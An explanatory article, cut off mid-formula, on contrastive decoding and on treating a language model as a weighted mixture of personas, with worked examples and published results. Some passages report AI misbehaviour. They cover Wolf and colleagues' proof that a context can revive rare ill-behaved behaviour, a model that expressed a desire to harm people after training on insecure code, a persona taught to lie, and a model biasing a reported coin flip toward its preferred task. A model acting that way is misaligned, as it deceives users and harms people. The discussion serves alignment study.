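# Contrastive decoding and persona distributions in language models, open and closed

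## Token probabilities, personas and the task of separating them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each word or piece of a word that could come next. Those probabilities depend on who seems to be writing. A physician's notes and a teenager's text message continue differently after the same opening words, and a model trained on both can continue in either manner. Researchers call such a character or consistent pattern of behaviour a persona, and each persona has its own probabilities for what comes next.

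Contrastive decoding is a family of methods for generating text from a language model by comparing two sets of next-word probabilities and favouring the words that are distinctive of one set. If the two sets come from different personas, the comparison can favour words characteristic of one persona over words the model would produce for almost any persona.

### From scores to an answer

Language models predict tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, a guide to the company's open-source program for splitting text, divides "tiktoken is great!" into six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". The spaces are part of the tokens. For English, OpenAI gives a rough rule of four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token, and warns that "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front can be different tokens.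 Comparing two distributions means comparing them token by token, so both must use the same list of tokens (the model's vocabulary) and the same way of splitting text.

At each position the last layer of the network computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. This score is the logit. It can be any number, positive or negative. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and for token i with logit zᵢ it reads:

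p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a positive number called the temperature. Exponentials are always positive, and dividing each one by their sum gives values that add up to one. These values form the next-token distribution.

In a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities at temperature T = 1 are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The first token's probability rises to 0.87 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.51 at T = 2. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) describe the extremes in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of text generation methods. As T approaches zero, decoding becomes greedy, always choosing the most likely token, while a high T pushes all tokens towards equal probability. Temperature never changes the order of the tokens. Raising it gives every unlikely token a larger share, including nonsensical ones,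 so it can't bring out one character's vocabulary in particular.

Some interfaces report logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities. In the toy example at T = 1 these are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, exactly one apart, like the logits. At temperature 1, a token's logprob is always its logit minus a constant shared by every token at that position. Anyone with the logprobs of the full vocabulary can therefore do nearly everything that the logits allow.

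One distribution covers one position. To produce an answer, the software draws a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, until it draws a token that marks the end or reaches a length limit. Each new distribution is conditional, meaning that it holds given everything before it: the prompt x and the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on already drawn. The probability of a whole answer of n tokens is the product

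P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

As Welleck and colleagues note, drawing token by token in this way is mathematically the same as drawing a complete answer from the model's distribution over answers. That distribution is too large to write out, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of only ten tokens. An early draw also changes the probabilities of later tokens, so an answer that happens to begin with "Well" has different likely continuations from one that begins with a number.

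### One model, many writers

A language model learns to continue text in different manners during pre-training, the first and largest phase of its training. Developers adjust the network to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text by many people. The result is a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from the AI company Anthropic, gives an example from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model was given the start of a story in which Linda wants a reference from her former colleague David, who has been quietly pursuing the same job. It continued the story with David writing a lukewarm letter. To predict text like that well, a model needs some representation of what David wants and what Linda does not know.

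A base model does not settle on one character beforehand. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chat system to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions about it, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the person regenerates that last reply, the system will sometimes name a different object that is equally consistent with its earlier answers. Each answer narrowed a set of candidates, and the system never chose one in advance. The paper describes characters in the same way, as a distribution that the model produces and the conversation refines. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, express this mixture view as a formula in which human text is a weighted sum over the possible speakers behind it.

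After pre-training, developers post-train the model by showing it dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjusting it until the assistant's replies suit them. One common technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which, as Anthropic defines it, people rank two or more example texts and training makes outputs similar to the higher-ranked ones more likely. The post-trained model has a polite, well-informed default character. Marks and colleagues hold that post-training mostly selects and refines one of the personas the model learned in pre-training, though they are unsure how fully this explains an assistant's behaviour.

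Post-training narrows a model's output. Kang and colleagues compared seven open models before and after post-training by measuring perplexity (roughly, how improbable a text is under a model, token by token) on human conversations and on the models' own samples. The base models assigned human turns about the same probability as their own samples. The post-trained models assigned very high probability to their own output and markedly lower probability to human turns. This is good evidence of a narrower default, but it doesn't show how much of the earlier range a suitable prompt can still bring back.

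The usual way to bring it back is with a system prompt. UVA RC's *Terminology*, a glossary from the University of Virginia's research computing group, defines this as a hidden prompt that sets the model's rules of behaviour for a whole conversation, including its role and tone. An example is "You are a six-year-old child." A system prompt adds text that the next-token distribution is conditioned on and leaves the network itself unchanged.

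Persona instructions work up to a point. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) started from 145,090 posts and comments by models with assigned personas, kept the 43 personas with at least 25 texts each, and trained a simple classifier on words and letter sequences to identify the persona behind each text. On the output of one model, Gemma, the classifier was right 50.8% of the time, 22 times the rate of chance. It may have relied on a persona's favourite subjects as much as its manner of speaking, but the personas clearly affected what the model wrote.

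A model's default behaviour also shows up in the text it generates. *ANIMASK* (2026) had six models play characters from 40 stories, starting at a chosen point in each, and compared the character's action at each of 3,846 decisions with the same model's action without the persona. In three-quarters of the decisions, the model's default action was already one the persona would accept. Where the two diverged, the default was more cautious. A played character's behaviour is therefore a poor guide to what the persona contributed unless there is a baseline to compare it with.

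### Iron's melting point, answered twice

*Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) begins with a failure of this kind. A model is told to play a six-year-old and asked for the melting point of iron. It answers 1,538 degrees Celsius, an answer few six-year-olds would give.

Suppose the same model receives the question under two system prompts, one for a helpful assistant and one for a six-year-old, and both answers have reached "Iron melts at". The assistant's answer would typically continue with "1,538 degrees Celsius", while a convincing child's might continue with "really, really hot". The probabilities below are invented to illustrate what may be happening at the next token.

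| Next token | Default assistant (invented) | Six-year-old (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| " 1" (the start of 1,538) | 0.620 | 0.40 |
| " about" | 0.200 | 0.15 |
| " approximately" | 0.150 | 0.02 |
| " a" | 0.020 | 0.15 |
| " really" | 0.002 | 0.20 |
| all other tokens | 0.008 | 0.08 |

The child's prompt makes " really" a hundred times more likely and " approximately" more than seven times less likely. Yet the first digit of the correct figure is still the most likely token in the right-hand column. Greedy decoding always picks it, and ordinary sampling at temperature 1 picks it two times in five, after which the rest of "1,538" almost always follows. A reader who saw only the finished answer would conclude that the instruction had no effect, but comparing the two columns clearly shows the influence of the six-year-old persona.

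A single sampled answer doesn't show whether the persona nearly always answers that way or did so by chance, or what else it would say one time in fifty. The distribution contains this information, which researchers need to measure how often a behaviour occurs or to simulate a varied population rather than one typical member.

### The task, and the access it needs

Separating a persona's probabilities from the rest takes five steps.

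1. Name the persona wanted. This is harder than it looks, because a short description fits very many people: as Kang and colleagues point out, two runs from the same few traits can produce speakers who contradict each other, without any error by the model.
2. Obtain two next-token distributions that differ in that persona and, as far as possible, in nothing else. They may come from two models, or from one model under two prompts. The question and the answer so far must be the same on both sides, or the difference will reflect those too.
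3. Combine the two, typically by raising each token's score in proportion to its lead in the wanted distribution over the other.
4. Sample a token from the combined distribution, append it to both texts, and return to step 2 for the next position. Every token of the answer thus requires two runs of a model.
5. Check the finished answers. Does the persona appear in them, and are they still sensible?

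For the last step, researchers often use a second model as judge. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) gave three open models 275 roles, with five system prompts for each role, and drew on a list of 240 questions meant to elicit different answers from different characters. A judge model then sorted the replies into three classes: fully in role, partly in role (the model still identifies itself as an AI but shows some of the role's attributes), or not in role. This kind of check gives little information about the probabilities of answers the models did not produce.

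How many of the five steps a person can carry out depends on what the model's owner lets them see.

| Access | What the user receives | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | finished answers | Steps 1 and 5 in full; in place of step 2, counts of how often each answer turns up in repeated sampling |
| Some logprobs | text, plus logprobs for the tokens drawn or for a few of the likeliest | A partial step 2, with gaps wherever a token is missing from one of the two lists |
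| Full logits | a score for every token at every position | All five steps |
| Weights | the network itself | All five steps, and also reading or changing its internal activations and training it further |

Other authors divide the range more coarsely. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) calls access black-box when a user sees only the output, and grey-box when the user also gets some extra information, such as the output's probability. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which is about outside testers of new models, puts logprobs, logits and even a view of internal activations into one grey-box class, below white-box access to everything. This grouping is reasonable for testers, because either logprobs or logits let them estimate directly how likely a behaviour is, without relying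 on repeated sampling alone. For contrastive decoding, the class is too broad. In the invented table, a user who could see only the three most likely tokens under each prompt would find " really" in the child's list but not in the assistant's, and so could not calculate the most informative ratio.

Dong and colleagues' method needs the full logits, so they tested it on open-weight models. The most powerful models are mostly closed and can be reached only through their providers' interfaces. Welleck and colleagues observed in 2024 that such interfaces increasingly omit next-token distributions, for practical and security reasons.

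## Which distribution counts as a persona's own

The five steps above call for a next-token distribution that belongs to the persona wanted. Researchers use the phrase "a persona's distribution" for three different things:

- A component is one part of a weighted sum. If a model's output blends the distributions of several writers, a component is the distribution of one writer with the others taken out.
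- A prompted distribution is what the model computes under a persona's system prompt.
- A contrasted distribution is what contrastive decoding makes out of two others.

A model directly outputs only the prompted distribution. Component distributions come from a theory about the model, and a contrasted distribution depends on the formula and on how strongly the user applies it. The three can give quite different probabilities for the same word.

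### A model as a weighted sum of writers

The theory behind components is the mixture view. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the probability of any text s as

P(s) = Σᵢ wᵢ Pᵢ(s)

Each Pᵢ is the distribution of one component, and the weights wᵢ are positive and add up to one. The components might be the sources of the training data, each weighted by its share of the text. Components can also be grouped. A group's weight is the sum of its members' weights, and its distribution is the weighted average of its members' distributions. Wolf and colleagues use this grouping to split a model into a well-behaved and an ill-behaved part with respect to one behaviour, such as politeness, which a scoring function rates from −1 to +1 for every sentence.

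One can decompose any distribution this way by sorting text by source, author or anything else, so the formula alone is no evidence about how a neural network works. The mixture view becomes a substantial claim when it adds that the components are recognisable characters with stable habits, and that these characters account for most of what the model writes.

### Two personas and a yes-or-no question

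An invented example with two personas, G and H, shows how the pieces fit together. G has weight 0.9 and answers a certain question "yes" with probability 0.8. H has weight 0.1 and answers "yes" with probability 0.2. The model's probability of "yes" is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

Anyone who knows H's weight and probability can recover G's probability from the total. H contributes 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Subtracting that leaves 0.72, and dividing by G's weight of 0.9 gives exactly G's probability, 0.8.

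A contrast instead exaggerates the difference between the model and H. One simple version squares the model's probabilities, divides them by H's, and rescales the results to add up to one. This gives 0.74² / 0.2 = 2.738 for "yes" and 0.26² / 0.8 = 0.0845 for "no". After rescaling, "yes" has probability 0.97, which is higher than for any persona in the example. A stronger version, which cubes the model's probabilities and divides them by the square of H's, gives 0.997.

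Exaggerating the probability from 0.8 to 0.97 may help a reader who wants text that is unmistakably not H's, but it gives the wrong number to a researcher who wants to know how often G would answer "yes".

### How the context changes the weights

The weights 0.9 and 0.1 hold only for an empty page. The sum in the mixture formula runs over whole texts, so everything already written is evidence about which persona is writing. After a context x, each persona has a new weight, which statisticians call its posterior weight:

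wᵢ(x) = wᵢ Pᵢ(x) / Σⱼ wⱼ Pⱼ(x)

A persona gains weight if it is more likely than the others to produce the context. The model's next-token distribution is the sum of the personas' own next-token distributions, each multiplied by its persona's new weight.

Suppose the model answers "no". G would have given that answer with probability 0.2 and H with probability 0.8. G's posterior weight is therefore 0.9 × 0.2 / 0.26, or 0.69, and H's rises from 0.1 to 0.31. If a similar question follows, and each persona answers it with the same probabilities as before, the model's probability of "yes" is 0.62. A second "no" raises H's weight to 0.64, which makes H more likely than G to be the writer, even though H was the rarer persona at the start.

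A persona prompt works in the same way under the mixture view. Suppose an instruction is 30 times likelier to appear before text by H than before text by G. H's weight rises to 0.77, and the model's probability of "yes" falls from 0.74 to 0.34. That is closer to H's own 0.2, but G still contributes more than half of the "yes" probability. Contrasting the prompted distribution with the default one, by squaring the former and dividing by the latter, overshoots:

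| Distribution someone might call H's | Probability of "yes" (invented) |
|---|---|
| H as a component | 0.20 |
| The model under H's prompt | 0.34 |
| The prompted model contrasted with the default | 0.08 |

A weaker contrast would land on 0.20, but only someone who already knew H's figure could choose the right strength.

The example also shows why a prompt brings out a common persona more faithfully than a rare one. An equally strong prompt for G would raise G's weight from 0.9 to above 0.99, and the model's "yes" probability would be almost exactly 0.8.

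### A theorem about small weights

Wolf and colleagues proved a general result about how far a context can shift the weights. It rests on three assumptions:

1. The model is a weighted sum of an ill-behaved and a well-behaved part, and the ill-behaved part has a weight above zero.
2. Whatever text comes before, the ill-behaved part's average behaviour score stays below some fixed negative number.
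3. The two parts remain distinguishable. In text drawn from the ill-behaved part, however long, the next sentence is on average likelier under that part than under the well-behaved part, by at least a fixed margin. The measure of this margin is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities.

Under these assumptions, some context will make the whole model behave about as badly as its ill-behaved part, however small that part's starting weight. The context length required grows only slowly as the weight shrinks. Training that makes a behaviour rare without removing it therefore can't guarantee that no context will bring it back.

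The proof is valid, but it is doubtful whether real models meet its assumptions. The second assumption requires a character whose average score never recovers, no matter what anyone writes to it, and few characters in ordinary text are so rigid. The third requires that the gap between the two parts never closes, though Wolf and colleagues show that a version of the result still holds if the gap shrinks slowly enough.

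In their analysis of conversations, the model's own replies also shift the weights. A well-behaved first reply is evidence for the well-behaved part and raises its weight for the rest of the exchange. A persona's share of a sampled answer can therefore rise or fall with each sentence, depending on what the model has already written.

### Choosing examples by a ratio

If a persona's posterior weight depends on the context, a sensible way to bring out that persona is to look for the context that raises its weight most. Choi and Li (2024), in *PICLe*, built a prompting method on this idea. They took over Wolf and colleagues' mixture and applied Bayes' rule, by which a statement x raises a persona's weight by the factor

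P(x | persona) / P(x)

The best examples to show a model are those with the highest ratio of probability under the persona to probability under the model as a whole.

Nobody can observe the persona's probability in the numerator, so Choi and Li estimated it by fine-tuning (further training) a copy of the model on a small set of statements connected with the persona. They then scored each statement by its log-probability under the fine-tuned copy minus its log-probability under the original, and placed the three highest-scoring statements, with the persona's answers, in front of each test question.

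They tested the method on 99 personas from a dataset by Anthropic. Each persona comes with 500 statements that fit it and 500 that do not, and the model has to reply "yes" or "no" when asked whether it would say a given statement. A coin would be right half the time. On a 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, the averages were:

| What preceded the question | Answers that matched the persona |
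|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.5% |
| An instruction to assume the named persona | 53.9% |
| The same, with a one-sentence description of the persona | 74.9% |
| Three random examples | 79.7% |
| Three examples likely under the fine-tuned copy | 72.1% |
| Three examples with the highest ratio | 88.1% |

The instruction to hold the persona did worse than no instruction. This is a reason not to treat a prompted distribution as the persona's component, although the result covers only one wording and one fairly old model. A one-sentence description of the same personas raised the figure by 21 points, so the distribution of "the model under a persona prompt" depends on how the prompt is written.

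Choosing statements by likelihood alone did worse than choosing at random, perhaps because a persona's most probable text is often text that almost anyone might produce. In Choi and Li's lists for a persona interested in literature, the likeliest statements were short and general, such as "Books are an important part of my life." Choosing by the ratio gave longer ones that fewer people would write, about discussing what poems mean or speculating on the biographical factors in a writer's work.

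The ratio's advantage shrank in an easier setting, where Choi and Li drew examples only from statements that fit the persona. Random choice reached 91.5% there, and a matching version of their own method reached 93.1%. Most of the gain came from showing the model any examples of the persona at all. All of these tests reduce a persona to one of two words, and Choi and Li leave free text to later work.

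### The same whole from different parts

In the example with G and H, the subtraction worked because the weights and H's probabilities were given. An observer who sees only the model's output knows just the combined probability, 0.74, which fits many other pairs of personas. For example, two equally weighted personas that answer "yes" with probabilities 0.9 and 0.58 also give 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.74. Statisticians call the components of a mixture non-identifiable when the mixture doesn't determine them.

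More observations help only with further assumptions. After one "no", the probability of "yes" to a similar question is 0.62 under the original pair and 0.64 under the new pair. A long enough series of answers could distinguish the pairs if each persona answered every question independently and with fixed probabilities. But characters in text do not answer independently, since a consistent speaker's second answer depends on the first. If each component can depend on the preceding text in any way, even complete knowledge of the model's distribution over whole texts does not determine the components. For instance, one can always split the distribution into two identical halves, or sort the same texts into different groups.

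Two kinds of extra knowledge would narrow the choice:

- A known component. If H's 0.2 is known but its weight is not, G's probability could be anything from 0.74, when H's weight is zero, to 1, when H's weight is 0.325. At a weight of 0.2 it would be 0.875. Knowing the weight as well fixes G completely.
- A context that only one persona produces. If G never opens a text with a certain phrase and H sometimes does, H's posterior weight after that phrase is 1, and the model's next-token distribution is H's own. The phrase can also reveal H's weight. If H uses it in one text out of five and the model produces it in one out of fifty, H's weight is 0.1.

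An exclusive phrase gives access to H's distribution only after that phrase, so how H would continue some other opening remains unknown. It is also hard to be sure that a phrase is exclusive, because somebody has probably quoted or parodied it in the billions of pages the model was trained on.

Published work has mostly avoided the problem. Wolf and colleagues write that there is no natural way to extract the true components from a general distribution, so their experiments used models fine-tuned to show one behaviour instead, as Choi and Li later did. Wolf and colleagues argue that such a substitute should resemble the true component if the original model learned from similar data. That is plausible, but the resemblance can't be checked without the true component.

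The problem also arises outside arithmetic. Marks and colleagues describe a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Post-training teaches the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob, who honestly doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. The answers could be the same word for word, even though the model contains a dishonest persona only in the first case.

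### Do the components exist?

Wolf and colleagues looked for signs of components in Llama 2. They fine-tuned a copy of the 13-billion-parameter chat model to be disagreeable, then gave both models the same passages of text generated by the copy. As the passages grew longer, the two models' distributions converged at about the rate the theory predicts. This supports the idea that context shifts a model towards a persona, but it is weaker evidence for fixed components, since any model that continues in the style of what it has just read would show a similar convergence.

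The paper's rough estimates for the starting weight of such a behaviour in the Llama family range from about one in 66 million to one in ten trillion. If these are even approximately right, subtracting the component from the default output would change almost nothing, because the component makes up so little of that output. The estimates come from fine-tuned substitutes and from an upper bound that may not be tight, and the paper leaves to future work whether, and how far, real models decompose into components.

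The persona selection model applies the same reasoning to training. According to Marks and colleagues, the characters learned in pre-training include many possible versions of the Assistant, including helpful, rude and manipulative ones. Each post-training example is evidence about which version is speaking, so it shifts weight toward the versions that would have given the approved reply. The result is still a distribution over versions.

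Some of the best evidence for this account comes from training with surprising side effects. Researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, stating for example that the United States has 38 states. Other researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it then expressed a desire to harm people. This wider effect disappeared when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code, which makes the same output a sign of obedience instead of malice. In each case the training seems to have raised the weight of a whole character along with the one habit it rewarded. Anthropic also reports that Assistant-like behaviour in open-weight models lines up with one direction in a space of personas, which fits the account.

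One critic who replied to the post objected that the theory could also have explained the opposite results. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so a model that stayed friendly after training on it would also have seemed to support the persona view. The critic asked for predictions made in advance. A co-author of the post answered that the training examples were too blatant to pass for ordinary carelessness. By his estimate, about a sixth of them opened a file to every user of the computer without being asked to. He added that the relevant comparison is the model's rate of malicious behaviour before and after training. The critic conceded that the bird names were harder to explain away. The demand for advance predictions still seems fair, because a theory that allows unlimited possible characters can fit almost any outcome.

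There is also evidence that post-training does more than reweight personas. No character in the pre-training text knew the special syntax that Anthropic's models use to call external tools. Another reader pointed out that learning this syntax takes more than a shift in the distribution of personas. Bayes' rule multiplies weights, so a persona that starts with zero weight stays at zero. Marks and colleagues allow for new abilities, which they describe as the model learning something about the Assistant. In the mixture formula, that means training has changed a component as well as the weights.

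A different difficulty is that the Assistant's preferences seem to affect what the model writes for other characters. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message that offers two tasks, one for heads and one for tails, and stops just before reporting the result of the coin flip. One task was of a kind the model prefers and the other was a harmful request. The model completed the message with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the post-trained model showed the same bias, while its base model typically gave the two results nearly equal probability. If the Assistant were one component among many, its preferences should not affect a coin toss that another character reports.

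Marks and colleagues offer several explanations and do not choose between them. The Assistant's traits may have leaked into every character the model writes. The model may have learned to tell stories in which events favour the Assistant. Or the network may have preferences of its own and play the Assistant as a role. They leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour its personas explain, and expect that much heavier post-training would allow more behaviour that belongs to no persona. Their impression was that personas did not explain less of the behaviour over the course of 2025, but they did not measure this. Another critic thought long reinforcement learning would change the Assistant until it resembled no one in the pre-training text, so that a list of familiar characters would no longer describe the model.

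Contrastive decoding preserves a trait that leaks equally into every character. If a bias multiplies the odds of some word by the same factor under two different persona prompts, squaring one distribution and dividing by the other leaves that factor unchanged. The method strengthens only the differences between the prompts, so a shared bias remains whether or not it comes from a persona.

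## Subtracting one model's predictions from another's

Contrastive decoding takes its name from a method that compares two models instead of two prompts. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) pairs a large language model with a small one and searches for text that is much more likely under the large model than the small one. Models of every size sometimes repeat themselves, drift off topic or use bland phrases, but small models do so more often. Subtracting the small model's predictions should therefore remove more of the large model's faults than of its strengths.

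Li and colleagues call the large model the expert and the small one the amateur. Other pairs differ in tone or training rather than skill, so more neutral terms are useful. The target distribution is the one whose distinctive tokens the method favours, and the contrast distribution is the one whose tokens it penalises.

### One token, step by step

The software repeats the same five steps for every token of the answer:

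1. Run both models on the same text, meaning the prompt and everything written so far.
2. Find the most likely token in the target distribution, and drop every token whose target probability is less than α times that. This rule is the plausibility cutoff. The number α lies between 0 and 1, and Li and colleagues set it to 0.1.
3. Score each surviving token by how much likelier it is under the target than under the contrast.
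4. Choose the token with the highest score, or turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax and draw one.
5. Append the token to both texts and return to step 1.

In Li and colleagues' version, the score of token i is the difference between its two logprobs:

score(i) = log p_target(i) − log p_contrast(i)

Without the cutoff, this score can favor nonsensical tokens, because the ratio of two tiny probabilities can be enormous. In one of the paper's examples, the large model gives the token "NetMessage", which makes no sense in the sentence, a probability of three in a billion. The small model's probability is roughly 40,000 times lower, so "NetMessage" scores higher than any sensible continuation.

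The cutoff also preserves easy choices. In another example, the models split "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn", and both give "orn" a probability of about 0.99 after "unic". The ratio is about 1 and the score about 0, so without the cutoff many poor tokens would score higher. But all the other tokens together have a probability of about 0.01, far below a tenth of 0.99, so the cutoff removes them and leaves only "orn". When the target distribution is spread over many tokens, the same α keeps dozens of candidates.

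### Two scores for the same four tokens

O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, rewrote the score in terms of logits and added a contrast strength β:

score(i) = (1 + β) · z_target(i) − β · z_contrast(i)

After a softmax, this gives each surviving token a probability proportional to

p_target(i) × (p_target(i) / p_contrast(i))^β

The formula starts with the target's own probability and adjusts it by the ratio. At β = 0 there is no adjustment, and only the cutoff applies. As β grows, the ratio has more influence, and in the limit the token with the highest ratio gets all the probability. This is also the token with the highest score under Li and colleagues' method. The two contrasts in the earlier example with personas G and H used this formula at β = 1 (squared probabilities) and β = 2 (cubed probabilities).

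An invented vocabulary of four tokens shows how the two scores differ.

| Token | Target | Contrast | Target ÷ contrast | Li and colleagues' score | Probability at β = 0.5, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.600 | 0.83 | −0.18 | 0.405 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.100 | 3.00 | 1.10 | 0.461 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.299 | 0.64 | −0.45 | 0.134 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10.00 | 2.30 | dropped |

Without a cutoff, D has the highest score under Li and colleagues' method, although the target model would produce it one time in a hundred. With α = 0.1, the threshold is a tenth of 0.50, or 0.05. D falls below it, which leaves B with the highest score. The later form with β = 0.5 also ranks B first, but only just ahead of A. Raising β to 2 would give B a probability of 0.86.

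Li and colleagues' score depends only on the ratio of the two models' probabilities once a token passes the cutoff. Two tokens with the same ratio get the same score, even if one is eight times as likely as the other under the target. This does little harm when the aim is to find one good text, but it distorts a sample. Sampling from a softmax over the scores would give A a probability of 0.19 and C a probability of 0.14, although the target gives A more than two and a half times as much as C. The later form is the better choice for anyone who wants a distribution that still resembles a persona's, with its distinctive words strengthened.

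The cutoff matters less at low β. Without it, D would have a probability of 0.027 at β = 0.5. That is still nearly three times its probability under the target, and such a word could be sampled at any of the hundreds of tokens in a long answer.

Some papers use a third notation that leaves the target logits unchanged and subtracts a fraction c of the contrast logits. When c = β / (1 + β), this ranks tokens exactly as the (1 + β) form does, but the distribution is flatter, as if the (1 + β) form were sampled at temperature 1 + β. A strength of 0.5 in this notation therefore corresponds to β = 1.

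The two models must share a vocabulary, and usually only models from the same family do, so most pairs come from within a family. A suitable small model from the same family is not always available. O'Brien and Lewis used a contrast model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and its weights are not public, so outsiders can't fully reproduce their main results.

### The first tests, on news and stories

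Li and colleagues prompted their models with the first 32 words of news articles, Wikipedia pages and stories, and generated 256 more tokens for each. The target models were GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and two OPT models, with 6.7 and 13 billion. The contrast model was the smallest in the same family, with 100 or 125 million. In the main experiments, the contrast model received only the last token of the prompt, which made it worse at staying on topic and gave the subtraction more to remove.

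The software used beam search rather than sampling. Beam search keeps the best few partial texts (five, in this case) and extends each before discarding the weakest. Human raters then compared the results with text from nucleus sampling, a standard method that draws each token from the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a set share, such as 95%.

Averaged over all settings, raters chose the contrastive text as more coherent 2.6 times as often as the nucleus text. For Wikipedia passages by the larger OPT model, they found the contrastive text more coherent in 56% of pairs and the nucleus text in 24%, and called the rest equal. The advantage in fluency was smaller, with raters choosing the contrastive text 1.4 times as often on average. But for stories by GPT-2 XL, they found the nucleus text more fluent, by 49% to 40%.

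Further tests varied one part of the method at a time. Most used MAUVE, a score that compares a set of generated texts with a set of human-written ones and approaches 1 as the two sets become more alike.

- Removing the cutoff lowered the MAUVE score from 0.92 to 0.01.
- Sampling from the scores, in place of beam search, lowered it to 0.85. Raters also found the searched text more coherent than the sampled text, by 54% to 42%, in the GPT-2 comparison.
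- A trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, gave only 0.73 as the contrast. It makes mistakes of its own that a large model would never make, so subtracting it does not pick out the large model's faults.
- Using one model on both sides produced highly repetitive text.

The last result follows from the formula. If the two distributions are identical, every surviving token scores zero, so the choice among them is arbitrary. The (1 + β) form would instead return the target distribution.

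These experiments are good evidence that the subtraction can improve a single text, but weaker evidence about distributions, since the version that sampled did worse than the one that searched. The approach also failed on summaries, where even a small model's most likely output is usually decent. Penalising that output lowered the quality scores below those of ordinary beam search.

### Grade-school arithmetic with a gentler subtraction

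O'Brien and Lewis applied the method to problems with a right answer. Their target models were the first LLaMA models, from 7 to 65 billion parameters and without any post-training. Each prompt contained eight worked examples that reasoned step by step, and the software always took the highest-scoring token. The main benchmark was GSM8K, a set of word problems in grade-school mathematics. The percentages solved, at α = 0.1 and with the 1.5-billion-parameter contrast model, were:

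| Target model | β = 0 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 10.7 | 11.5 | 13.6 | 11.0 |
| 13 billion | 17.0 | 21.0 | 22.9 | 20.4 |
| 30 billion | 35.2 | 40.0 | 43.4 | 42.0 |
| 65 billion | 51.0 | 57.7 | 56.8 | 44.6 |

The best of these scores slightly exceeded the 57.1 then reported for GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT. The table's more useful result today is that a moderate subtraction helped at every model size, but at β = 1 the largest model did worse than with no subtraction.

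Contrastive decoding did not improve results on every task. On MATH, a much harder set of problems, the largest model's score fell from 10.6% to 10.3%. Results on common-sense questions were mixed, with losses for the smaller models. Scores also fell on two tests of factual recall, from 72.2 to 69.9 on TriviaQA and from 60.0 to 57.8 on OpenBookQA. When O'Brien and Lewis removed the step-by-step reasoning from the GSM8K examples, the consistent improvement disappeared.

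A manual comparison of 100 GSM8K answers produced each way found more arithmetic errors in the contrastive answers (8 against 4), but fewer missing steps (20 against 22) and misunderstandings (21 against 24). These differences are too small to prove much. A larger automatic comparison, of 26,000 sampled answers, found that the contrastive ones copied less of the question's wording. Weak models often copy the question, so this fits the idea that the subtraction removes habits common to both models.

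The samples in that comparison came from another experiment, which is more relevant to someone studying a distribution. O'Brien and Lewis drew 20 answers to each question and took the most common one. The largest model solved 68.0% of GSM8K this way with ordinary sampling and 74.0% with contrastive sampling. Applying the cutoff without the subtraction did not help once they drew many answers. Sampling from a contrasted distribution can therefore work well, at least when the final answer is the most common of many samples.

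The choice of contrast model mattered as much as β. The largest model scored 51.0 with ordinary decoding. Contrasting it with a fully trained 7-billion-parameter model lowered its score to 49.9, but using a copy of that smaller model from a tenth of the way through its training raised the score to 57.0. The contrast model thus has to be clearly weaker than the target, either because it is smaller or because it has learned less. O'Brien and Lewis also tried the largest model as its own contrast, with wrong solutions in the contrast prompt. This scored 52.0, barely better than ordinary decoding.

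A small contrast model also adds little computation. Running a 1.5-billion-parameter model alongside a 65-billion-parameter one added an estimated total of about 3%, including the effect of slightly longer answers.

### Extrapolating to a model nobody trained

Why should subtracting a worse model make a better one? Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, offer a more precise account than the removal of bad habits. The (1 + β) score can be rearranged as

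z_target + β · (z_target − z_contrast)

The formula starts with the large model's logit for each token and extrapolates the change from the small model. If the logit is higher in the large model than in the small one, the formula raises it further, and if it is lower, the formula lowers it further.

Suppose that each token's logit follows a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of model size. The formula then gives exactly the logits of a larger model from the same family. Chang and colleagues prove this in the third notation. Expressed with β, the size of the imaginary model is

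N_target × (N_target / N_contrast)^β

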